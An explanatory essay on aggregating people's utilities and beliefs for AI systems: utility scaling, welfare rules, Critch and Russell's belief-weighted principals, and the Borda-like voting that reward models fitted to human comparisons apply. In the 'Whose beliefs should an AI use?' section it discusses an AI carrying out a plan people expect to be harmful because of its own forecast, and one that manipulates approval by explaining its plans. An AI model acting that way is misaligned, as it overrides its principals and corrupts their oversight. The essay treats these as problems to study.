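Harsanyi replied that Sen proposed to evaluate policies with these utilities while refusing to call them welfare, which he described as a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point but was right not to be persuaded by it. In her view, the word "well-being" did not refer to one definite quantity before decision theory. In an analogy of hers that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk repeat, someone who says one box is twice the size of another might mean its side length, the area of a face or its volume. On this view, Harsanyi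 was free to choose a measure, and there was no true one to confuse it with.

Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that a related reply by John Broome and Mathias Risse identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he still finds it normatively inadequate. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) report that economists who already rejected utilitarianism on principle tended to endorse Sen's critique without examining it further, while those who worked with utilitarian models made little effort to answer it. Mongin (1994) says that the better-known part of the dispute, about how utilitarianism distributes welfare, has little to do with the theorem.

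Even if Greaves is right about the word, a developer still has to decide which quantity to add. Suppose P and Q both say a compromise is halfway between their best and worst alternatives, but P hates gambling. P might value the compromise as much as a gamble with a 90 percent chance of the best alternative and a 10 percent chance of the worst. The compromise would then have a utility of 0.9 for P, compared with 0.5 for Q. The developer has to decide whether P's dislike of gambling should add 0.4 to the compromise's total, and that is more than a question about language.

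Wojtowicz and colleagues define a person's utilities by how reliably the person picks one option over another, not by choices between gambles. Harsanyi's theorem supports adding those utilities only if the two methods give scales that differ at most in their zero point and unit. Inferring utilities from comparisons also has problems of its own.

### Would a fair group toss a coin?

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise. Suppose two patients, P and Q, need the only available kidney equally badly and would benefit from it equally. Giving it to P is then as good as giving it to Q. If the group follows expected utility theory, tossing a coin between them must also be as good as giving the kidney to P. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives Q a fair chance.

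With equal weights, the sum is 1 whether P gets the kidney outright or each patient has an even chance. A system that maximises the sum may therefore toss the coin, but only if doing so doesn't lower the sum. If the toss caused a delay that lowered the chance of a successful transplant from 90 percent to 89, the system would have to skip it.

One reply is to describe the outcomes more fully. Losing a fair draw is different from never having had a chance, and if Q minds the difference, it belongs in Q's utility. This reply defends the theorem only if unfairness makes somebody worse off. If both patients care only about getting the kidney, fairness is in nobody's utility, so the sum can't reflect it.

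Another reply is that Diamond's preference is unstable. Once the coin has landed in P's favour, the group can again choose between giving P the kidney and tossing a coin. If tossing was better the first time, it seems to be better now, so the group would keep tossing and never give anyone the kidney. Diamond's defenders can answer that Q has already had a chance. That answer is sensible, but it makes the group's ranking of the remaining options depend on chances that have already passed.

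### Ten times the scale, the same preferences

Suppose the group chooses by adding utilities. P gets 1 from X and 0 from Y, and Q gets 0 from X and 1 from Y, so the alternatives tie. Multiplying Q's utilities by ten makes Y win by 10 to 1. Q still ranks every alternative and every gamble exactly as before, so Q's choices could not show which scale is right.

The same issue comes up in work on organ transplants. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation with Human Values*, used about 40 questions per participant to learn how much importance people attach to objectives such as survival after a transplant, deaths on the waiting list and equity. They combined the answers into a single measure and optimised an allocation policy for it. On that measure, their policy achieved 95 percent of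 what was possible with hindsight, while the current US policy achieved 66 percent. They note that rescaling a person's importance scores leaves that person's preferences unchanged, and they fix the scale by convention, making either the scores or their squares add up to 1, depending on which suits the algorithm.

The choice of convention is harmless when the aim is to learn what one person wants, but it can matter when different people's scores are added together. Suppose P cares only about survival, while Q cares equally about survival and equity. If each person's scores must add up to 1, P's are 1 and 0, and Q's are 0.5 and 0.5. If the squares of the scores must add up to 1 instead, P's stay the same, but Q's become 0.71 and 0.71. Now suppose policy X provides 1 unit of survival and no equity, while policy Y provides no survival and 2.7 units of equity. X wins under the first convention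 by 1.5 to 1.35, and Y wins under the second by 1.91 to 1.71.

A developer could instead normalise by range, giving each person's best alternative a utility of 1 and their worst 0. This assumes that the distance from best to worst matters equally for everyone. The Boston parent whose options differ by ten minutes would count as much as the one whose options differ by more than two hours, which erases the difference that cardinal preferences were supposed to capture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two related worries, about expensive tastes and adaptive preferences. In the second case, someone who has learned to expect little may easily reach the top of the scale.

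Range normalisation also makes the result depend on extreme alternatives. Adding a third alternative, Z, can break the earlier tie between X and Y. P finds Z as much worse than Y as Y is worse than X, while Q puts Z halfway between the other two. P's normalised utilities become 1 for X, 0.5 for Y and 0 for Z, while Q's remain 0 for X and 1 for Y, so Y now beats X by 1.5 to 1. Anyone who can put forward a proposal that P hates can therefore weaken P's influence on everything else. Some failure of this kind was unavoidable, because the procedure gives the same result whatever scales people start with and Sen's extension of Arrow's theorem therefore applies. In this case, the procedure violates the independence condition.

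Variance normalisation rescales each person's utilities so that everyone's have the same spread across the alternatives. This assumes that people deserve equal influence over the whole set of alternatives, and it gives more weight to those who like only a few of them. Suppose there are ten alternatives. P gets 1 from X and 0 from the rest, while Q gets 1 from five of the others and 0 from the rest. Under range normalisation, X ties with each of Q's favourites. Under variance normalisation, the gap between X and the other alternatives is 3.3 for P, while the gap between Q's favourites and the rest is only 2 for Q, so X wins. If someone adds 90 more alternatives, half of which Q likes and none of which P likes, P's gap rises to about 10 and Q's stays at 2. Adding near-copies of existing alternatives could have this effect, which is a weakness variance normalisation shares with the Borda rule.

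Another approach is to find a unit that means the same thing to everyone. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends comparisons between people and uses the smallest increase in happiness a person can perceive as the unit, an idea from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk object that this assumes each such increase is worth the same to everyone, so people who notice finer differences would count as gaining more from the same improvement in their circumstances. Health economists sometimes ask how many years in one state of health are as good as one year in a better state, but this assumes that well-being adds up over time. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* argues more generally in its summary that Harsanyi's approach requires a very large amount of information, which people may be unable to get in most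 real situations.

### Sum, minimum or product

Even if the developer has found a common scale with a meaningful zero, they still have to choose a rule for combining utilities. Suppose one alternative gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The product below is for one person from each half.

| Rule | 2 for everyone | 3 for half, 1 for half | Result |
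|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian welfare (average) | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| Maximin (minimum) | 2 | 1 | Equal outcome |
| Nash welfare (product) | 4 | 3 | Equal outcome |

If we raise the luckier half from 3 to 3.5, the average becomes 2.25 and the utilitarian rule picks the unequal outcome. The product is only 3.5, so Nash welfare still favours equality. It favours the unequal outcome only once the luckier half gets more than 4. Maximin favours equality however much the luckier half gets, as long as the other half has less than 2. *Leximin* refines maximin by breaking ties based on the second-worst-off person, then the third-worst-off, and so on.

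Axioms can single out each of these rules. The derivations of the sum and the product are nearly identical. Both require the group's ranking to be complete and transitive, treat everyone alike, and respect unanimity. The sum also requires that the ranking stay the same when we add a constant to each person's utilities, even if the constant differs from person to person. Suppose the group ranked $(4, 0)$ above $(2, 2)$. If we subtract 2 from P's utilities and add 2 to Q's, the group must rank $(2, 2)$ above $(0, 4)$. But $(0, 4)$ is as good as $(4, 0)$ if the group treats people alike, so $(2, 2)$ is above $(4, 0)$, a contradiction. The opposite ranking fails in the same way, so the two outcomes tie. The same argument works for any two outcomes with the same sum, and unanimity then puts larger sums above smaller ones.

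We get the product if we assume that all utilities are positive and instead require that the group's ranking stay the same when we multiply each person's utilities by a different positive number. Suppose the group ranked $(4, 1)$ above $(2, 2)$. Halving P's utilities and doubling Q's turns these into $(2, 2)$ and $(1, 4)$, so the group must also rank $(2, 2)$ above $(1, 4)$, which leads to the same contradiction. Outcomes with the same product therefore tie.

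Nash welfare avoids the scale problem, because multiplying Q's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten. But the result can depend on where each person's zero is set. If the luckier half gets 3.5, the equal outcome wins by 4 to 3.5, but adding 10 to every utility makes it lose by 144 to 148.5. In bargaining theory, where the rule originated, zero is what each side gets if the talks fail. An AI developer would have to choose some equivalent. The rule also fails with negative utilities, because the product of two large losses is a large positive number.

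Maximin arises when a rule can compare only people's levels of utility. Blackorby and Bossert report that if such a rule is also continuous, treats people alike and respects unanimity, it must maximise the utility of whoever occupies some fixed position, such as the best off, the median or the worst off. If the rule must also never rank a change as worse when a better-off person loses, a worse-off person gains and their order stays the same, the only option left is maximin, which maximises the utility of the worst off.

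A theorem by Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers applies when there are at least three people and both levels and differences are comparable, but the zero point is arbitrary. It assumes equal treatment, a minimal concern for equity, and a stronger unanimity condition under which a change is an improvement if someone gains and nobody loses. It also assumes that people whom a choice doesn't affect have no influence on it. Only leximin and the utilitarian sum meet these conditions, though the theorem doesn't determine how the sum breaks ties. Requiring continuity leaves only the sum, while allowing comparisons of levels but not differences leaves only leximin. Nash welfare is excluded because it depends on where zero is.

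### The utility monster

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick gave a well-known objection to adding utilities. He imagined a utility monster, a being that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. If a thousand people each lose 1 unit and the monster gains 1,001, the sum goes up, so a utilitarian system would have to impose those losses.

The philosopher Jake Nebel points out that Harsanyi's premises don't create utility monsters without a further assumption, such as that utilities have no upper limit. If a developer normalises everyone's utilities to lie between 0 and 1 and weights people equally, nobody can outweigh a thousand people who each have a lot to lose. But the same limit would apply to someone in agony whose relief would make many others slightly less comfortable, so it can also hide real differences in need. If people may report utilities on an open-ended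 scale, anyone can pose as a utility monster by inflating their numbers.

Nash welfare limits the monster's influence without capping its utility. A rise from 1,000 to 2,000 for the monster only offsets one other person's fall from 2 to 1. Maximin ignores the monster unless it is the worst off, but it can direct everything to someone who is badly off and hard to help. If the worst-off person is at 1 and an enormous effort could bring them to 1.01, maximin requires that effort even if a thousand others fall from 10 to 2.

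## What if people disagree about facts as well as goals?

The sum, the minimum and the product combine what people want, but people also disagree about what a policy will do. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example that everyone wants peace and prosperity, but people have widely differing ideas about how to achieve them. They point out that Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities does not cover this kind of disagreement, because it assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities.

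The two-person proof in the previous section needed both people to be indifferent between two bets on a fair coin. The first bet pays $(p, q)$ on heads and $(0, 0)$ on tails, and the second pays $(p, 0)$ on heads and $(0, q)$ on tails. Suppose instead that P gives heads a probability of 0.9 and Q gives it 0.1. P is still indifferent, but Q values the first bet at $0.1q$ and the second at $0.9q$. The group then has no reason to treat the bets as equal, so the proof no longer works.

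### Weights that follow predictions

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) work out what happens to the weights when beliefs differ. They consider an agent that acts for several *principals*, who may be people, companies or states. The agent's policy is meant to be *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another. Each principal judges policies by their own beliefs.

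In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet.

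A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a sum with fixed weights can't follow that policy, because its choice doesn't depend on the colour. If the weights add up to 1, it halves the cake when Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, gives it all to Alice when her weight is higher, and gives it all to Bob when her weight is lower.

The solution is to let the weights move. If the agent may randomise between policies, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, each calculated with that principal's own beliefs. We can split this sum according to what the agent might observe:

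$$\sum_j w_j\,\mathbb{E}_j[U_j] \;=\; \sum_o \sum_j w_j\,P_j(o)\,\mathbb{E}_j[U_j \mid o].$$

Here $P_j(o)$ is the probability that principal $j$ gives to observation $o$. The agent can plan separately for each observation, so once it has seen $o$, it should maximise the inner sum. In that sum, principal $j$'s weight is no longer $w_j$ but

$$w_j \times P_j(o).$$

After each observation, the agent multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what it observed. If everyone has the same beliefs, all the weights change by the same factor, so they stay fixed relative to each other, as Harsanyi's weights do.

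Suppose two principals start with equal weights of 0.5. One gives rain a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. If it rains, the weights become 0.45 and 0.05, a ratio of nine to one. With the same forecasts the next day, more rain would make the ratio 81 to one, while a dry day would make the weights equal again.

Both principals can accept this in advance, because each expects to win. Each thinks there is a 90 percent chance of ending up with nine tenths of the weight and a 10 percent chance of ending up with one tenth, so each expects 82 percent of the weight on average. They can't both be right, since their weights add up to 100 percent. The cake bet has the same flaw. Whatever the true probability of a red cake, Alice's and Bob's average utilities from the bet add up to 30, compared with 40 if the robot halves the cake.

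### Does the loser still count?

After the rain, the new weights apply to all the agent's decisions, including those unrelated to the weather. With weights of nine to one, the agent would impose a loss of 8 on the second principal to gain 1 for the first. But a good weather forecast is no evidence that the forecaster's goals deserve more weight. Critch (2017) observes in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work, that the mathematics is the same as for an agent unsure which principal has both the right facts and the right values. He calls this link between facts and values a fiction.

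In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell built such an agent and placed it in a small grid world with two goals. One principal wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed each move had a 20 percent chance of going wrong.

In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each success cut the second principal's relative weight by a fifth. After eight successes, that weight had fallen to 17 percent of its starting level, and the agent turned towards goal 1. The second principal's expected reward, estimated from that principal's own beliefs, then dropped sharply. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed. The first principal had considered failure impossible, so that principal's weight fell to zero. Weights are updated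 by multiplication, so it stayed at zero and the first principal permanently lost all influence.

Desai and colleagues acknowledge that losing parties may be tempted to end the cooperation. If two companies have negotiated a contract, it is fair to reply that the loser is still represented, because the agent is carrying out a plan the loser agreed to. A whole population has not negotiated such a plan, and its members have not learned each other's beliefs and settled into a lasting disagreement, as Critch and Russell assume the principals have. Most people would never have knowingly staked their future influence on a forecast, and those with the least access to good information would probably lose the most.

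Critch notes that a policy that serves one player and ignores the other is also Pareto-optimal, so Pareto optimality doesn't protect players from being ignored. Critch also notes that players may have reasons to misstate their beliefs.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

The argument for moving weights relies on both principals preferring the bet. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that this kind of agreement should not count. He calls unanimity *spurious* when people's reasons for the same preference conflict.

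Mongin's example is a poor, traditional country that could get a bridge to a richer, rapidly modernising neighbour. Some of its people expect the bridge to end the old way of life, and they would be glad if it did. The rest love the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring a few conveniences without threatening it. Everyone wants the bridge, but they disagree about both what it will do and what would be good. Mongin argues that a preference isn't in itself a reason for society to act. Only the reasons behind it could be, and here those reasons conflict. The agreement therefore doesn't justify building the bridge, but it isn't a reason against building it either.

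Gilboa and colleagues give the example of two gentlemen who both want to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, so he prefers to fight only if he puts his own chance of winning above five in six. At least one of them must be badly overconfident, because they can't both be that likely to win. Society therefore need not rank the duel above no duel just because both men do.

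In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) accept trade based on different tastes, because tastes can't be wrong, but argue that trade based on incompatible beliefs suggests somebody is mistaken. They would count a unanimous preference only if a single belief could justify it for everyone. The cake bet fails this test because Alice gains from it only if the probability of red is above two thirds, and Bob only if it is below one third.

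Mongin thinks unanimity can be spurious even when nobody is uncertain. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will bring conveniences and destroy the old way of life. Some people want only the conveniences and others want only the destruction, but both groups accept the bridge. He says society still has no reason to endorse their shared preference. This seems too strict, because most political compromises work like that.

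### One set of beliefs for the group

A group could instead adopt a single set of probabilities and a single utility function. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979, and Mongin in the 1990s, showed that this generally conflicts with unanimity. Suppose the group must follow the same axioms of rational choice as its members, and the members' beliefs and tastes differ enough. If the group respects every unanimous strict preference, its probabilities or its utilities must be those of one member. Under a stronger unanimity condition, no rule is possible.

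The cake example shows the clash. Averaging Alice's and Bob's beliefs gives red a probability of 0.5. With equal weights on their utilities, the bet then scores 15 and halving the cake scores 20, so the group rejects a bet that both members want. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa noticed in 1968 that the same thing can happen with a panel of experts, and he thought the choice based on the averages was right.

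Relaxing the standard of rationality doesn't help much. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, lets people consider many probability distributions and find some more plausible than others. The group must still ignore somebody unless there is a distribution that everyone considers most plausible, and even a slight difference can prevent that. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) adds a condition that the group may rank one option at least as high as another only if some member does. The group can then avoid ignoring anyone only if all its members share a single distribution.

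Gilboa and colleagues instead weaken unanimity to a *restricted Pareto condition*, which applies only to alternatives whose outcome probabilities everyone agrees on. If everyone is indifferent between two such alternatives, the group must be indifferent too. They prove that this condition holds exactly when the group's utility is a weighted sum of people's utilities and its probabilities are a weighted average of their probabilities. Ruling out negative weights requires further conditions.

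A condition about shared beliefs determines how to combine different ones. The proof starts with an event that everyone gives a probability of one half. Everyone is indifferent between betting on the event and betting against it, so the group must be too, which means it also gives the event a probability of one half. The rest of the proof extends this to all events. The weights on beliefs don't have to match the weights on utilities, so a poor forecaster can have little influence on the group's forecast and still have full influence on its goals.

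However, shared probabilities can mislead when people have different information. Mongin describes an urn in which only a few balls are white, say one in 100. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Both balls happen to be white. Each person thinks the other was 99 percent likely to have drawn black, so each gives a probability of only 1 percent that the number of white balls drawn is even. The average is also 1 percent. But an observer who hears both answers can work out that both people drew white, so the number is certainly even. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a related criticism, arguing that a planner who knew people's beliefs well enough to apply the restricted condition could already have pooled their private information.

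Averaging can also give different results depending on whether the group averages before or after learning from new evidence. Suppose our two weather forecasters predict rain with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 every day, whatever happened the day before. Their average for tomorrow is 0.5. If it rains today and the group averages their forecasts again, it still gets 0.5. But if the group treats its first average as its own belief and updates that by Bayes' rule, it gets 0.82, because the rain is evidence that the first forecaster is right.

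Dietrich (2021) proves in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that, under mild conditions, only one family of rules keeps the group rational both at a given moment and as it learns. These rules add up people's values but combine their beliefs *geometrically*, by multiplying their probabilities, each raised to some power, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. This gives the right answer for the urn, because each person assigns zero probability to having drawn black. But if even one person wrongly considers something impossible, the whole group must treat it as impossible too. And with equal powers, the rain forecast would stay at 0.5 however often it rained.

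Averaging once and then updating may be more attractive. After one rainy day, the group trusts the first forecaster nine times as much as the second, just as in Critch and Russell's theorem, but the weights on the two people's goals stay equal. But the result depends on when the group does the averaging.

### Whose beliefs should an AI use?

Suppose an AI system is deciding whether to build a flood barrier for ten people. The barrier would cost each person 1 and, if there is a flood, save each person 10. One person thinks the probability of a flood is 50 percent, and the other nine think it is 1 percent.

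If the system keeps each person's own beliefs and gives everyone equal weight, the expected savings are 5 for the worried resident and 0.1 for each of the others. The total of 5.9 is less than the cost of 10, so the system doesn't build the barrier. Taking a simple average of everyone's beliefs leads to the same decision. If a flood comes, Critch and Russell's rule multiplies the worried resident's weight by 50 relative to each neighbour's. By then it is too late for the barrier, and the neighbours, who have already lost their homes, have much less influence over later decisions.

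Keeping people's own beliefs can still make it easier to reach an agreement. Critch and Russell consider two nations that could either share a powerful AI system or race to build rival ones. Sharing is more appealing if each nation, judging by its own beliefs, expects to do well out of it.

Pooling keeps people from losing influence because they forecast badly, but it can overrule a preference that everyone shares, as in the cake example. Someone also has to decide how much weight each person's beliefs get. Equal weights are easy to defend politically, but here they let nine poorly informed people outweigh the one who may have studied the river.

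The system could also rely on its own forecast. If it correctly puts the probability of a flood at 50 percent, it builds the barrier, and everyone gains by their own standards. But nine of the ten residents think they are paying for nothing, and they may have no way to check. The essay *Policy Alignment* describes a more worrying case, in which an AI expects a plan to do great good, people expect it to do great harm, and there is no time to find out who is right. An AI that serves people's goals according to its own beliefs would carry out the plan. The essay proposes that an AI should instead do what people would want it to do, given their own beliefs.

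A commenter on the essay, originally titled *policy approval*, objected that an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket even if its owner would be against it. The reply was that the owner will want the AI to buy the ticket if they have good reason to trust its predictions, and otherwise has no reason to want that. This seems right but incomplete. It suggests that a system should be allowed to use its own forecasts only after it has built up a record that people can check. But that record is weak evidence of how well the system forecasts rare or unprecedented events, which may be where its judgment matters most. The commenter also pointed out that if the system can win people's approval by explaining its plans, it can manipulate that approval.

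Pooling beliefs and replacing them with better ones both require a developer to separate what people believe from what they want. *Policy Alignment* notes that choices alone can't show the difference, because a person who ignores a possibility may think it unlikely or may not care about it. Comparisons of chatbot responses have the same limitation. A labeler who rejects an answer about a medicine may think it is false, or true but too blunt. The reward model receives the same data either way, so it can learn a mistaken belief as if it were a preference.

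## Which voting rule does training on human comparisons already apply?

When labelers want different things, fitting a reward model to their comparisons determines whose preferences prevail. In an idealised setting, the fitted model ranks the options by the Borda rule.

Suppose 55 percent of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C and the other 45 percent rank them B, C, A, where C is a slightly worse copy of B. These are the rankings from Maskin's example, with the options renamed. A reward model fitted only to comparisons of A and B scores A higher, but one fitted to all three pairs scores B highest.

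### Why the scores follow the Borda rule

Write $p(y,z)$ for the share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$, and $\sigma$ for the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry model. If labelers compare every pair equally often, the developer looks for the scores $r$ that minimise

$$L(r) = -\sum_{y \neq z} p(y,z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big).$$

Assume for now that every response has its own score, which the developer can adjust without affecting the others. At the minimum, no small change to $r(y)$ improves the fit, so the derivative with respect to $r(y)$ is zero. That gives

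$$\sum_{z \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) = \sum_{z \neq y} p(y,z).$$

Dividing both sides by the number of rivals gives the model's predicted win rate for $y$ on the left and $y$'s actual win rate on the right. If the model predicts that a response will win 60 percent of its comparisons and it actually wins 70 percent, raising the response's score improves the fit until the two rates match.

The actual win rate is the Borda score, and the fitted scores put responses in the same order. Adding one half to both sides, as if $y$ also tied with itself, makes the left side a sum over all the responses. This sum is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every $y$, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher fitted score.

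In the example, the Borda scores are 55 percent for A, 72.5 for B and 22.5 for C. If we fix A's score at 0, the best fit gives B a score of 0.53 and C a score of −0.99. These scores imply the following predictions:

| Comparison | People who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 37% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

Every prediction is wrong, but each response's average is exactly right. The model even predicts that most people prefer B to A.

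The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the matching condition in 1929, in a paper on rating tournament players. Halpern and colleagues trace several later rediscoveries, including one by Bradley and Terry. All of this work assumed that the comparisons came from a Bradley-Terry model. If they do, the predictions are right for every pair and nobody's preferences need to be traded off. *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) stated the result in nearly its present form, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied it to RLHF.

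Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a comparison but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the labeler's identity or instructions. In one part of a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, raters were supposed to prefer helpful and honest responses, while in another they were supposed to prefer responses that didn't go along with harmful requests. Training a reward model on both parts combines the two standards by Borda count, with each standard weighted by the number of comparisons in its part.

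Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable responses over those that a narrow majority backs strongly, and that critics think this rewards blandness. In the example, though, B wins only because the 45 percent happen to rank C between B and A, not because it has broad appeal.

### Taking a majority vote on each pair first

Some developers ask several labelers about the same pair and keep only the most common answer. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the voting rule. If each label records what most of the population prefers, a response's win rate is the share of rivals that it beats by majority. Ranking responses by that share is *Copeland's rule*. For example, if A beats both B and C, and B beats C, then A wins.

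With these labels, the plain loss has no minimum, because A wins every comparison and raising its score always lowers the loss slightly. Siththaranjan and colleagues analyse a version with a penalty on the squares of the scores, which keeps the scores finite and leaves the ranking by win rate unchanged.

Because A is a Condorcet winner, Copeland's rule stops C from helping B. The rule is less reliable when the majorities form a cycle. In Condorcet's three-voter example, each alternative has one win. If we add a slightly worse copy of one alternative, the original and the alternative that beats it both move up to two wins, while the third stays at one. Copeland's rule also ignores the size of a majority, so the labels would be the same if 95 percent of people preferred A.

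A few labelers per pair aren't enough to turn the Borda rule into Copeland's. If 55 percent of people prefer A to B, a majority of three randomly chosen people will prefer A only 57 percent of the time. With three labelers per pair, A's win rate is 57 percent and B's is 71 percent, so B still wins. The developer would need at least 19 labelers per pair for A to win.

Majority voting can also hide that people would have accepted more than one response. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 20 Malaysian participants from several ethnic groups. Language models wrote three responses to each prompt about contentious local subjects such as religion, language and labour. Three participants judged the responses to each prompt and could accept as many as they liked. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79 percent), at least two responses were each accepted by two or more of the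 three raters. For a question about using Malay in a private company, for example, all three raters accepted practical workplace advice, and two also accepted an answer about language and national identity. A rule that kept only the most widely accepted response would have discarded the second answer.

The 79 percent is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65 percent of all the responses, and if each rating had been an independent draw with that probability, about 80 percent of prompts would have shown the same pattern. The count therefore can't show that the discarded responses represented distinct cultural viewpoints. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of that, but Chua and colleagues give only a few examples. On 44 prompts, the choice of winner was also arbitrary because there was a tie for first place.

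Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model, and one wouldn't necessarily discard the runner-up. It could score two popular responses almost equally, and any loss of the runner-up would then come from later training that favours the higher-scoring response. Their stronger point is that when developers ask labelers to pick one of two responses, the labelers can't report that both are acceptable.

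### When one answer appears many times

Halpern and colleagues note that a language model tends to produce the same few answers in many different wordings, so near-copies are probably common among chatbot responses. The number of variants of each answer depends on how the developer sampled and filtered the responses, which has little to do with what people want.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) define when a training method is robust to near-copies. If someone adds a response similar enough to an existing one, the two should get almost the same score, and the scores of all the earlier responses should barely change. They prove that the standard fit, with its penalty on large scores, doesn't have this property.

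Procaccia and colleagues fix this by giving less weight to responses that have close neighbours. They treat all possible responses as points in a space, and weight each sampled response by the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other sampled response. The weight of a comparison is the product of the two responses' weights. In their example, three responses sit at three corners of a square and have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth response next to the third reduces the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24, and the two neighbours share the remaining 0.42. They prove that the weighted fit is robust to near-copies and ranks responses by their weighted win rates.

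They also tested both methods on descriptions of Paris. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of labeler, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the standard method, descriptions about romance scored highest on average at first, but descriptions about art scored highest after the researchers added near-copies to the data. Under the weighted method, the averages stayed about the same. The researchers acknowledge that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" may not divide so neatly by topic. The test shows that the problem can occur, but not how often.

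A still loses in our example when the responses are weighted. Suppose A has a weight of one half, and B and C have a quarter each. If we count a response's comparison with itself as a tie, B's weighted win rate is 60 percent and A's is 52.5 percent. The theorem assumes that as two responses become more alike, each labeler's choice between them approaches 50-50. That assumption fails here because every labeler still prefers B to C. If labelers split evenly between B and C, A would win by 52.5 to 47.5, as it did before C was added.

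The unweighted fit would also put A first if labelers split evenly, so the weights aren't needed in that case. They help when the copies are of a third response, D. Suppose 55 percent still prefer A to B, while A beats D with 52 percent and B beats D with 60 percent. A's unweighted average win rate is 53.5 percent and B's is 52.5 percent. Adding one indistinguishable copy of D puts B ahead by 55 to 53, because B does better than A against D and that comparison now counts twice. Splitting D's weight between the two copies puts A back in front.

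The repair also depends on how the developer measures similarity. Procaccia and colleagues used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. An answer that recommends 5 milligrams of a drug and one that recommends 50 milligrams might have very similar embeddings, so the method would give both a low weight as near-copies. A garbled answer unlike any other might get a high weight, so other responses' results against it would matter a lot. Halpern and colleagues write that the developer has to specify when two responses count as close, instead of having to find duplicates.

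### How a reward model can overrule everyone

If each response has its own score, the fit at least respects unanimity. When everyone ranks X above Y, X beats any third response at least as often as Y does, so X has the higher Borda score. But a real reward model calculates its scores from features of the text, using the same parameters for every response, so adjusting a parameter to correct one score changes other scores too.

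Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, showed that such a model can rank Y above X even though everyone prefers X. Their result covers linear rewards, which are weighted sums of fixed features. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the counterexample, and it is easier to follow if we call its two features detail and warmth. It starts with three responses:

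| Response | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

The majority value detail and warmth equally, so they rank the responses 1, 2, 3. A minority want as little detail as possible and don't care about warmth, so they rank them 3, 2, 1. Because the second ranking reverses the first, the best-fitting scores are equally spaced. Detail falls in equal steps from response 1 to response 3, but warmth doesn't, so the best linear reward gives a positive weight to detail and zero weight to warmth.

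We can now add a near-twin of each response. The twin of response 3 has 0.01 less detail and 0.02 more warmth. The majority prefer this twin because it gains more warmth than it loses detail, and the minority prefer it because it has less detail. But the best linear reward still puts almost all its weight on detail, so it scores the twin below response 3.

The unanimous comparison has little influence because the twins' features are so similar that getting their order wrong barely increases the loss. The disputed comparisons involve much larger differences in features, so they largely determine the weights. They also keep the weights from growing, since a large gap in scores adds a lot to the loss whenever a labeler chooses the lower-scored response. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this to a limited budget, most of which goes to comparisons that are frequent or involve large differences.

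A more flexible reward model doesn't guarantee unanimity either. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure can still occur if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitable limits on its parameters. For polynomials, their counterexample needs 8 responses at degree 2 and 112 at degree 10. The dataset that causes the failure depends on the degree, however, and a polynomial of high enough degree can score each response in any fixed dataset independently. The theorems therefore don't show that a particular large reward model fails this way on its own training data. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to transformers, the networks behind current language models.

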